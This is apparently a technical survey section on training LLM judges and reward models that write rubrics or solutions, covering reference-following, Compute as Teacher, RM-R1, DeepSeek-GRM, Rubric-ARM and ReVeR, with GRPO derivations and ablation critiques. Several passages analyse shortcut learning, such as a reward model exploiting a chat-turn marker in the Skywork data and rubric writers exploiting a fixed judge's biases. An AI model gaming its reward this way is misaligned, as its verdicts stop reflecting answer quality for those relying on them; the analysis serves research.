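A reference from elsewhere should break this circle, provided that the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the reference might name Jens Lehmann. The judges' task was to mark answers by the reference they had, so "accuracy" here means obedience to it. These are the results in per cent for science questions, with another answer of the same general type as the false reference:

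| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference in substance because they conflicted with its prior knowledge. Instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Grading accuracy dropped less when the false references were more plausible.

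Keeping its own answer when the reference disagrees helps a judge if the reference is wrong and hurts if the judge is wrong. GPT-5 would follow the reference whether it contained an expert's correction or a typing error.

Lee and colleagues also tried false references that matched the judge's own mistaken answer, and the drop almost disappeared. A wrong solution that a judge writes for itself is a reference of this kind, so no conflicting answer keeps the judge from following it. The same test is encouraging for expert references, because the judge followed the original reference about as well as the false one, even though the original contradicted its answer. Models seem to resist a reference mainly when they are confident in a different answer, and they may be less confident in their mistaken answers than in their correct ones.

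### Compute as Teacher: a reference from several attempts

If one attempt at a solution is unreliable, several attempts might correct one another. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, use this idea to train a policy without any human labels. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the policy, which keeps the weights it had before training, reads the eight answers and merges them into a single "pseudo-reference".
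3. If software can check the answers, it compares each one's final result with that of the pseudo-reference. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
4. If software can't check them, the frozen copy turns the pseudo-reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o checks every answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share that the answer meets.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, while the frozen copy stays the same.

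The paper gives the example of a user with mildly raised blood pressure. The five criteria include suggesting lifestyle changes, recommending a healthcare provider and avoiding a definitive diagnosis. An answer that meets all but the diagnosis criterion scores 4/5 = 0.8.

The frozen copy doesn't see the original prompt. Including the prompt made almost no difference in an early test, and leaving it out discourages the copy from just writing a ninth answer.

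Merging can produce something better than any of the attempts. One problem defines a sequence of complex numbers in which each term comes from the one before by the rule *F*(*z*) = (*z* + *i*)/(*z* − *i*), starting from 1/137 + *i*, and asks for term 2002. The sequence repeats every three steps, so term 2002 equals term 1:

$$z_1=\frac{\frac{1}{137}+2i}{\frac{1}{137}}=1+274i$$

All eight attempts got the wrong answer. One made a division error that left an extra 137 in the denominator, and another made a mistake with the 137s at about the same point. The merged solution combined the correct steps from the attempts and reached the right answer.

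Such rescues occur on about 1% of problems. More often, merging improves on a majority vote. With Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the merged answer differed from the majority on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86.3% of those cases. Merging depends on having varied attempts. Given only one, the copy reached an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the attempt itself. Given eight, it reached 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the majority vote.

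Seeing the candidate answers misled GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' test, but it helps here. When the eight attempts go wrong in different places, the model can compare them and reconcile the differences. If all eight make the same mistake, no disagreement reveals it, so the pseudo-reference will probably repeat the mistake and training will reward it.

Jayalath and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and they held out 500 for testing with physician-written rubrics. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and the policy trained on the same problems it was tested on, without their answers. In the table, "merged" is the score of the frozen copy's merged answers before any training.

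| Policy | HealthBench: initial | merged | trained | MATH-500: initial | merged | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The trained policies matched or beat the merged answers while writing one answer instead of nine. The gains stop once the eight attempts become so similar that the copy has few differences left to reconcile.

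Llama's final score depended heavily on how the pseudo-reference was turned into a reward. When a judge model decided only whether each health answer was equivalent to the pseudo-reference, Llama finished at 0.18, far below its starting score. It reached 0.38 with yes-or-no criteria written from the pseudo-reference, and 0.34 with criteria written from the question alone.

Some of the HealthBench gains may come from learning GPT-4o's biases, because it graded the answers in both training and the final test. The test used physicians' rubrics, so GPT-4o applied different criteria there, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

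### When more than one answer is right

Llama's collapse shows a general weakness of references. A good health answer can differ from the reference in content, order and emphasis, and a judge that checks for equivalence will reject it.

Judging short factual answers against a reference requires a rule for what counts as a match. The guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) accept any answer that means the same as one of several references. If the reference is "December 20", then "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the addition isn't wrong, but "December" fails.

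Even maths answers need rules for what counts as a match. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 maths gradings by each of three judges that had been given the correct answer. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15%, GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10%, and every error involved units. Comparing answers character by character, as *Compute as Teacher* does for maths, is consistent but can reject a correct value written in another form. *JudgeBench* had the same problem with automatic checkers, so it used a second language model to re-grade the answers and dropped those on which the model and the checker disagreed.

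A correct reference can make judging worse on open-ended tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), judges looked for errors in news summaries. Showing them the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. Judges given the reference without the article did no better than judges given only the summary they were checking. References did help on questions with a single answer.

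Criteria allow more freedom than a model answer, but they can include its accidental details. One published rubric from *Compute as Teacher* grades a hospital admission note for a man with a stroke. The user mentioned warfarin and high cholesterol. The rubric requires the note to list a statin and to record that the patient has no chest pain and no recent head injury, none of which the user mentioned. These details most likely came from the pseudo-reference. The rubric therefore gives more marks to a note that invents them than to one that leaves them out, which is dangerous in a medical record.

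### When is a better reference worth paying for?

A reference from a person or a stronger model helps most when the judge often fails to solve the problem and its errors match the policy's. In the illustration, the judge with *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.335. A reference that is right 95% of the time, with *m* = 0.3 for the rest, raises this to about 0.968. The same reference would raise the accuracy of a judge that already solves 90% of problems, also with *m* = 0.3, from 0.935 to about 0.968. The gain is more than nineteen times as large for the first judge.

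These calculations assume that the judge follows the reference, which GPT-4o often did not do, and that the stronger model's errors are unrelated to the policy's. A stronger model from the same family may raise *s* without lowering *m* much, so a model from another developer could be the better choice even if it solves slightly fewer problems.

One reference can be used to judge every answer to its prompt, so the work of producing it is spread over more verdicts when it is reused. References are therefore more worthwhile in training, where a policy may answer the same prompt many times, than in one-off comparisons. A practical approach is to have the judge attempt a sample of problems with known answers, and to use references for the subjects in which it does badly.

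Paying for a larger judge instead may help less than expected. Kumar and colleagues compared judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. When the judges assessed whether claims matched source documents, the lowest score with the source was 0.775 and the highest without it was 0.587, where chance is 0.5. The experiment tested source documents, not reference solutions, but the result probably also applies to facts that the judge doesn't know.

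Some human labels remain necessary, if only to measure how good the judge is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a few true labels are used to correct many machine judgments, and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still take at least 500 with such a judge.

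## How are reward models trained to write rubrics and solutions?

Developers usually start with distillation, then use reinforcement learning on the evaluations that the reward model writes itself. They do this because preference pairs contain no rubrics or solutions for the model to copy.

### Distillation in RM-R1

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues collected about 72,000 preference pairs and used about 8,700 of them for distillation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged each pair and wrote a trace, the full text from the rubric or solution to the verdict. About 25% of the traces were wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For each of these, OpenAI's o3 was given the original prompt, the wrong trace and the correct verdict, and wrote a corrected trace. The researchers used Claude first because it did well on easier tasks and took safety into account, whereas o3 did better on hard tasks but tended to put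 helpfulness ahead of safety.

The student learns to predict each trace one token at a time. Let *x* be the prompt together with both answers, and *y* the trace followed by the correct letter. Training minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log r_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $r_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given everything before it. A token that the model expected with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it expected with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

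The loss weights every token equally, so in an 800-token trace the final letter, which gives the verdict, contributes one term out of 800. Nearly all of the training goes into the wording of the rubric and the evaluation. The student can learn to put accuracy first for a medical question, but a wrong verdict adds hardly more to its loss than any other mispredicted word.

### When the teacher knows the answer

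o3 knew the right verdict when it wrote its corrections, but the student won't know it when it judges a new pair. Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy for university. One answer recommends a light machine, the other a powerful one, and the label favours the light one. A teacher that knows this can open with "portability, 50%", and the rest of the evaluation follows easily. The student sees the same question and the same two answers, but nothing in them shows that portability should count for half.

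The loss still rewards the student for predicting that opening. Write *T* for the teacher and *l* for the label. The student's loss is lowest when it writes traces *z* with the probability

$$p^*(z\mid x)=\sum_{l}P(l\mid x)\,T(z\mid x,l)$$

The ideal student averages the teacher's traces over the possible labels, so it learns to guess a winner and then argue for it. If light laptops win 60% of comparisons with powerful ones, the student stresses portability 60% of the time and power 40% of the time, and each time writes a confident evaluation in favour of the matching answer.

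Showing the teacher the label does less harm when it leads to a reason that the student could have found. A teacher given the coat's correct price, £108, may correct its own arithmetic, and the student can learn to do that arithmetic. Showing the label is riskier for matters of judgment. In RM-R1's data, the traces that o3 rewrote came mainly from hard chat questions, where the choice of criteria matters most.

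The problem is bigger for Rubric-ARM's rubric writer, which gets only the prompt, while its teacher also got the answers. If the good answer happened to mention battery life, the teacher may have made that a criterion. Nothing in the prompt shows that battery life distinguished the two answers, so the rubric writer has to guess at such details or use general criteria.

### Using labels only as a filter

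*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses label-blind distillation to avoid the mismatch. The teacher for ReVeR, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then judges the two answers in separate runs, without seeing the label or the other answer. Software checks the label only after the teacher has finished all its text, and keeps the pair if the output is valid and the preferred answer has the higher score.

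Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 (73%) passed this test. Each passing pair supplied one example for the rubric writer and two for the judge. Among the 11,078 rejected pairs, the teacher had preferred the wrong answer in 74.2%, scored the two answers equally in 19.5% and produced invalid output in 6.3%. The pass rate ranged from 67.9% for HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, to 83.1% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model.

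The labels still influence the training data, since a rubric that leads to the labelled verdict is more likely to be kept. But the teacher wrote every kept rubric from the same information the student will have. The loss also excludes the output of the judge's Python programs, because the student will get that output from a real interpreter.

The filter discards the pairs that the teacher misjudged, which probably include many of the hardest. Chen and colleagues instead kept such pairs and had o3 rewrite the traces. The filter also tests only the ranking, so a teacher that scored two answers at random would still pass about half the time, and its rubrics for those pairs would go into the training data.

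Label-blind distillation is well motivated, but its benefit is hard to measure from the published results. The models compared with ReVeR used different teachers and base models, and most had no programs to check mechanical rules. A direct test would have the same teacher write one set of traces with access to the labels and one without, then train the same student model on each set.

### DeepSeek-GRM: with and without hints

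Liu and colleagues used both kinds of trace to train DeepSeek-GRM, with a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT). In its first stage, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote three evaluations of each example without being told which answer was best. The researchers discarded evaluations that didn't give the best answer the highest score. They also dropped an example as too easy if all three evaluations were right.

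For some examples, the teacher rarely ranked the answers correctly within three attempts. The researchers therefore added "hinted sampling", in which the prompt names the best answer and the teacher writes one evaluation. They discarded a hinted evaluation only if it still ranked the answers wrongly. In some hinted evaluations, the teacher took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, as we would expect when it no longer needs the analysis to find the best answer.

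The hinted traces still helped. Without them, the model's average accuracy after the first stage fell by 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 points without the unhinted traces. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may explain why the hinted traces helped less. Another possible reason is that each example had only one hinted attempt but three unhinted ones.

The first stage used about 186,000 of these filtered evaluations and over a million general instruction examples. Leaving out the general examples lowered the average far more, from 68.8 to 63.3. The student was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had only been pretrained on text, so it also had to learn to follow instructions.

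Liu and colleagues also used the rejected traces, which imitation alone doesn't use, to help train a separate scalar model called the "meta RM". This model predicts whether an evaluation reached the right ranking, so its training needs examples of bad evaluations. When DeepSeek-GRM judges the same answers many times, the meta RM picks out the more trustworthy evaluations before the scores are added up.

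### Rewarding only the verdict

During reinforcement learning, no teacher supplies the text. Chen and colleagues treat the reward model as a policy and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,j)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r_\theta\,\|\,r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *j* is everything the model writes, and *R* is the reward of 1 or −1 for the final letter. The second term penalizes drift from $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

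DeepSeek-GRM uses a similar reward. An output earns 1 if it gives the best answer a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. The training data also includes single answers known to be right or wrong, which the model must score as exactly 1 or 0, respectively.

Chen and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001, while Liu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. When β was too small, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench and the harmlessness questions in RMB. Liu and colleagues also rely on the penalty to preserve the output format, since they don't reward format separately. Chen and colleagues tried a format reward, but it made no significant difference because distillation had already taught the model the format.

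### GRPO with seven outputs

Both teams use GRPO. Older methods such as PPO, from which GRPO is derived, train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline. RM-R1 writes seven outputs for each preference pair. The advantage of output *i*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

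$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_7)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_7)}$$

Suppose five of the seven outputs pick the right answer. The mean reward is (5 − 2)/7 ≈ 0.43 and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.43)/0.90 ≈ +0.63, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.43)/0.90 ≈ −1.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so the rarer result has the stronger effect:

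| Correct outputs out of seven | Advantage of a correct output | Advantage of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| 3 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| 5 | +0.63 | −1.58 |
| 6 | +0.41 | −2.45 |
| 7 | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Rewards of 1 and 0 would therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1.

If all seven outputs are right, or all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the pair. For a pair that the model judges correctly 90% of the time, a group of seven has a 48% chance of being unanimous. For DeepSeek-GRM's groups of four, the chance is 66%. Liu and colleagues reduce this waste by removing examples that a smaller model had judged correctly three times out of three. ReVeR's training uses "dynamic sampling", which skips unanimous groups and draws others in their place.

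The advantages then enter the quantity that GRPO maximises, along with the drift penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

*G* is the size of the group and |*j_i*| is the length of output *i*. The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the output. RM-R1 uses ε = 0.2, so once a token in a correct output has become 20% more likely, that output no longer raises its probability. The limit matters because the model goes through several updates before it writes new outputs.

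### What the reward does to the rubric

Every token in an output has the same advantage, so the rubric's reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct. In one of the seven outputs for the grieving user, the rubric is sensible, but the model misreads an answer and picks the wrong one. In another, the rubric gives most of the weight to length, and the model happens to pick the right answer. Training discourages every token of the sensible rubric with an advantage of −1.58 and reinforces every token of the length-based rubric with an advantage of +0.63.

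A bad rubric can lead to a correct verdict by accident, and a good one to a wrong verdict, but such accidents may cancel out over thousands of pairs. If good rubrics lead to correct verdicts more often than bad ones, the model will on average learn to write better rubrics. But if the rubric only justifies a verdict the model would have reached anyway, the reward carries no information about which criteria were good, and the model can drift towards writing any rubric that doesn't make its verdicts less accurate. Some researchers therefore also reward the judgments on individual criteria.

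The same applies to solutions, since training also reinforces a wrong solution whenever it leads to the right letter.

### A marker that gave the answer away

Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the Skywork preference data, a popular training set of about 80,000 pairs, that shows how an outcome-only reward can go wrong. About 30% of the dataset comes from a source called magpie_ultra, which consists mainly of maths and code. In every pair from this source, only the rejected answer contained a formatting marker that opens a new turn in a chat. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the accepted ones were usually single replies.

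A reward model can judge all these pairs correctly by looking for the marker. Suppose 30% of the training pairs have the flaw and the model judges the rest with 75% accuracy. Using the marker would raise its overall accuracy to 82.5% and its average reward from 0.50 to 0.65. It could do this without solving any of the flawed problems, while still writing a neat solution each time.

The drift penalty offers little protection, since a model can change its verdicts on these pairs without changing much of its text. Chen and colleagues removed all the data from this source. DeepSeek-GRM, Rubric-ARM and ReVeR also used Skywork data, so they would have needed to do the same or rule out the shortcut another way.

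### Cold and warm starts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes sometimes. If a model writes a good rubric for a certain kind of question once in a hundred attempts, a group of seven attempts has a 7% chance of containing one. If distillation raises the rate to one in five, the chance rises to 79%. Chen and colleagues say they distill first because weaker models often fail to find good rubrics for chat questions by trial and error.

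The researchers compared training from a cold start with training after distillation, using a model with 14 billion parameters. From a cold start, the model's outputs grew steadily longer during training. Near the end, training became unstable and the reward fell sharply, which the researchers think may be a sign of overfitting. After distillation, the outputs started out longer, then became shorter before growing again, while the reward rose steadily throughout.

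The two reward curves aren't on the same scale. The cold-start run gave one point for the right answer and another for the right format, whereas the run after distillation gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A model with perfect format and 85% accuracy would average 1.85 in the cold-start run and 0.70 in the other. Because the runs used different rewards, the comparison doesn't prove that distillation alone made training stable.

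DeepSeek-GRM improved even from a cold start. When Liu and colleagues left out the filtered evaluations and kept only the general instruction data, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 66.1 to 68.7. Imitating the filtered evaluations first brought accuracy to 68.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.9. Reinforcement learning alone therefore gained almost as much as imitation alone, and combining them added 1.2 points over reinforcement learning alone. A warm start seems useful but not essential, at least for a 27-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions.

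Chen and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning for the three RM-R1 models built on distilled reasoning models, because the distilled models had already learned to reason from about 800,000 examples.

### RM-R1's argument for reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues also argue formally that distillation leaves shortcuts in place, while reinforcement learning removes them. They compare a robust judging rule, which always gives the correct verdict, with a trivial one, such as "pick the longer answer", which usually gives the same verdict but is sometimes wrong. The two rules disagree in a share δ of all cases and a share ε of the cases in the distillation data.

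Their lemma assumes that developers build the distillation data by keeping only high-reward cases, and that the rules disagree more often in the low-reward cases they throw away. If a share α of cases passes the filter and the rules disagree in a share λ of the rest, then

$$\delta=\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\lambda,\qquad \delta-\varepsilon=(1-\alpha)(\lambda-\varepsilon)>0$$

Suppose 75% of cases pass, and the rules disagree in 4% of those and 40% of the others. Then ε is 4% and δ is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 40% = 13%. Switching from the trivial rule to the robust one removes a model's errors on 4% of the distillation data, but gains it reward in 13% of cases during reinforcement learning. The paper's main proposition is that reinforcement learning therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to abandon the trivial rule.

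The algebra is right, but the assumption about filtering doesn't describe RM-R1. Chen and colleagues kept the cases that Claude got wrong and had o3 correct the traces, so the distillation data includes the hard cases in which shortcuts fail. If the 8,700 pairs are typical of the whole dataset, ε and δ are equal and the advantage disappears. The lemma fits ReVeR better because ReVeR's filter removed 27% of the pairs.

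RM-R1 writes new outputs during reinforcement learning, but only about a fixed set of preference pairs, so it doesn't get the new cases that the argument also relies on. Writing seven evaluations of a pair doesn't change whether its longer answer is the better one. If a shortcut works on every pair in the training data, as the Skywork marker did in the flawed part, δ is zero for those pairs and reinforcement learning creates no pressure to remove the shortcut.

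Chen and colleagues add that a small distillation set might contain no cases where the shortcut fails. This is plausible only if such failures are very rare. If the shortcut fails once in 10,000 pairs, a random set of 8,700 has a 42% chance of containing no failures, while a set of 64,000 will almost certainly contain at least one. If it fails once in 1,000 pairs, even the smaller set should contain about nine.

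A simpler argument for reinforcement learning is that it rewards only the verdict, whereas distillation spreads its loss over hundreds of tokens, only one of which is the verdict. The proposition leaves out this difference because it measures both methods by how often the verdict is wrong. RM-R1's results partly support this argument. The distilled model averaged 81.2 after further training with reinforcement learning, compared with 77.8 after further training only to predict the correct letter.

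### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

When one model writes both the rubric and the evaluation, GRPO can't tell which of them caused a wrong verdict. Using two models makes it possible to train one at a time. Xu and colleagues do this for Rubric-ARM, starting with two copies of Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Both copies first learn by imitation, and then training alternates between them:

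1. The rubric writer stays fixed. It writes one rubric for each preference pair, and the system stores the rubric for reuse.
2. GRPO trains the judge on those rubrics, with seven judgments per pair. The judge earns a point for the right verdict and a separate format reward for explaining its view of every criterion before it decides.
3. The judge stays fixed, and GRPO trains the rubric writer with six rubrics per prompt. The judge gives one verdict with each rubric, and the rubric earns 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
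4. The cycle repeats on new data, for three rounds in all.

In the third step, the judge always chooses its most probable next token, so the same rubric and answers should produce the same verdict. If four of the six rubrics lead to the right verdict and two don't, the rubrics must have made the difference. This is a much clearer signal than RM-R1's rubrics get, but it still contains some noise. When the two verdicts are almost equally probable, a small change in a rubric's wording might change the outcome, and the rubric writer would then learn from a difference that was accidental.

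The format reward makes the judge discuss every criterion, but it doesn't check whether the judge is right about any of them.

The scheme resembles expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting statistical models with latent variables. Here, the latent variables are the rubrics. Training the judge makes the labels more probable given the current rubrics, and training the rubric writer makes it more likely to write rubrics that lead the judge to those labels.

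### Why the judge goes first

Xu and colleagues argue that training should start with the judge because the rubric writer's updates are noisier. Let *p* be the probability that the judge is right with rubric *r*. Let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the directions in which an update would move the judge and the rubric writer. With a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's update is

$$p(1-p)\,\|u_j\|^2$$

For the rubric writer, it is

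$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\|u_r\|^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_r\big(p\,u_r\big)$$

The extra term arises because each sampled rubric updates the writer in a different direction. The first term reflects randomness in the judge's verdict, and it shrinks as the judge improves: *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 when the judge is right 60% of the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time. A better judge therefore gives the rubric writer more reliable feedback, which is a sensible reason to train the judge first.

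The paper's theorem that the rubric writer's updates have higher variance than the judge's is less convincing. It assumes that the writer's updates aren't too small relative to the judge's. Xu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because both models produce texts of similar length, but they don't report measurements of the updates. The theorem also includes variation between rubrics in the writer's variance but not in the judge's, because it holds the judge's rubric fixed. And it analyses a simpler update than GRPO, without the group average that GRPO subtracts to reduce variance.

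On ten tests, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8. Rubric-RM, a similar system trained only by imitation, averaged 70.1, and the untrained Qwen-3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and judge, averaged 58.9. Rubric-ARM's average fell to 72.4 when the researchers trained the rubric writer first, and to 72.6 when they removed the format reward.

One test, the part of RewardBench 2 on precise instructions, accounts for about 70% of one drop in the average and 75% of the other. Accuracy on that test fell from 41.9 to 24.4 with the order reversed and to 25.6 without the format reward. On four of the ten tests, training the rubric writer first worked slightly better.

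Taking a majority vote of five judgments also reduced both losses, from 2.4 points to 1.3 for reversing the order and from 2.2 to 0.7 for removing the format reward. Much of the default recipe's benefit may therefore come from more consistent judgments, especially when checking exact requirements. The evidence doesn't show that training the judge first is better in general.

### Training a rubric writer against a fixed judge

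ReVeR uses a simpler scheme in which the judge stays fixed after distillation and GRPO trains only the rubric writer, on 7,118 preference pairs from HelpSteer2. The writer produces five rubrics for each prompt. The judge scores both answers separately under each rubric, and the rubric receives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores strictly higher. Ties, reversed rankings and invalid outputs receive 0. Each update covers 32 prompts, or 160 rubrics and 320 evaluations.

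Distillation raised ReVeR's average accuracy by 11.1 points, from the untrained model's 57.0 to 68.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it by one point, to 69.1. This comparison favors distillation because it trained both models, while reinforcement learning trained only one.

Despite the gain, training made the model's rubrics less like those that experts write. A rubric that leaves two answers tied earns no reward, even if both answers meet every important requirement. The model therefore has an incentive to add criteria that separate the two answers, whether or not an expert would include them. The reward also doesn't depend on how carefully the model analyses the task, and the reasoning before each rubric shrank to less than half its former length.

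With a fixed judge, the rubric writer's training target doesn't change, which makes training simpler and probably more stable. But the rubric writer can adapt to the judge's weaknesses. For example, if the judge tends to give whichever answer people prefer high marks for "practical advice", the rubric writer will be rewarded for including that criterion even when the user didn't ask for advice. Alternating training changes the judge between rounds, so a rubric that exploits one version may not work with the next. However, the two models could develop shared conventions that improve their joint accuracy but mean little to anyone else. According to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, RUBRIC-ARROW, another system from 2026, extends alternating training to judges that score one answer at a time.

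## How much of the accuracy comes from the rubric or solution itself?

A finished reward model differs from the language model it started as in its training data, reinforcement learning, output length, and the rubric or solution it writes. To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation of RM-R1, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. Reinforcement learning accounted for about two-thirds of RM-R1's 5.6-point improvement on RewardBench, while the instruction to write a rubric accounted for 0.6 points.

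### RM-R1, one component at a time

The researchers began with the instruction-following version of Qwen 2.5, at 32 billion parameters. Each row adds one component to the row above:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
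| + task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The version without rubrics is still prompted to compare the two answers and write an evaluation before naming the winner. The increase from 89.5 to 90.1 therefore measures what a rubric adds to free-form reasoning.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 8.1 points on reasoning and 7.2 on Chat Hard, a set of pairs chosen to mislead a judge. It lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues write that this step only "slightly improves" hard chat and reasoning, which seems to understate the gains in their table.

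The rubric instruction raised accuracy slightly on Chat Hard (1.0 point) and safety (1.1 points), where a list of criteria should be most likely to help. It made no difference on reasoning.

Adding task classification raised the reasoning score from 94.2 to 96.3. Before this step was added, the model wrote a rubric for every prompt, including maths problems. It now solves reasoning problems before judging the answers, instead of writing rubrics for them. The gain probably comes from the solutions, though the experiment can't separate their effect from the benefit of dropping unhelpful rubrics.

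Distillation brought the chat score back to 95.3, still just below the untrained model's, and lowered the reasoning score by 1.1 points. It seems mainly to have repaired damage from reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues conclude that classification, distillation and reinforcement learning are all "indispensable", but their evidence for classification and distillation is differences of 0.7 and 0.6 points on one benchmark. They also never removed the rubric from the finished recipe, in which the model has learned from distilled traces that contain rubrics.

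### Could the small steps be chance?

RewardBench has 2,985 items: 358 for chat, 456 for Chat Hard, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. (The RM-R1 paper lists the last two figures the other way round.) The rubric instruction increased the number of correctly judged items by roughly two in chat, five in Chat Hard and eight in safety, and reduced it by three in reasoning, for a net gain of about 12.

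The average gives each category equal weight, so one chat item counts as much as four reasoning items. Let *q* be the share of items on which exactly one of two versions is right, and assume it is the same in every category. The standard error of the difference between their averages is then roughly

$$\frac14\sqrt{q\left(\frac1{358}+\frac1{456}+\frac1{740}+\frac1{1431}\right)}$$

Chen and colleagues don't report *q*. If it is 6%, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the true effect behind the rubric's measured 0.6-point gain could be anything from slight harm to a gain of about 1.5 points. The overall gain from distillation is just as uncertain. Reinforcement learning's 3.7-point gain is far outside this range even if *q* is 12%. The classification step's 2.1-point gain on reasoning is also far outside it, at about three standard errors for that category.

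This covers only the choice of test items. Training is also random, and Chen and colleagues report a single result for each version, with no repeated runs or intervals. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained smaller reward models three times each and found standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 points on RewardBench. If RM-R1 varies as much, two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 0.6 points.

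### Writing something against writing nothing

Chen and colleagues also trained models to output only the letter of the better answer. These are the scores on three benchmarks:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| RM-R1, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Letter only, distillation pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
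| Distilled traces, same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

RM-R1's average lead of 3.8 points comes mostly from RMB, where it leads by 7.1. It leads by 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench. The researchers ran the ablation only on RewardBench, where writing before the verdict makes the least difference. A rubric might help more on RMB, but nobody has published that test for RM-R1.

The letter-only model's RMB score also did not improve with about eight times as many pairs, going from 66.9 to 65.9. This may mean that models that write before judging generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

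The two models in the full-data comparison differ in training method as well as output, because the letter-only model learned only by imitation, while RM-R1 also learned by reinforcement learning. The models in the last two rows both learned by imitation, and the one that writes before judging still scored 2.6 points higher. But it was trained on reasoning from Claude and o3, so it received much more information from each pair. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rubric, because RM-R1 also writes solutions and evaluations.

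*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) contains a similar test without self-written rubrics. Its models (RRMs) reason at length under a prompt that lists the same few general criteria for every question, such as accuracy and harmlessness. The comparison models (DirectJudge) had the same starting models and training data but answered immediately. With 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench and DirectJudge 90.4. RRM scored higher in the reasoning category (98.3 against 90.9) but lower in Chat Hard (81.1 against 85.1). With 7 billion parameters, RRM scored 10.5 points higher in reasoning and 4.8 points lower in safety.

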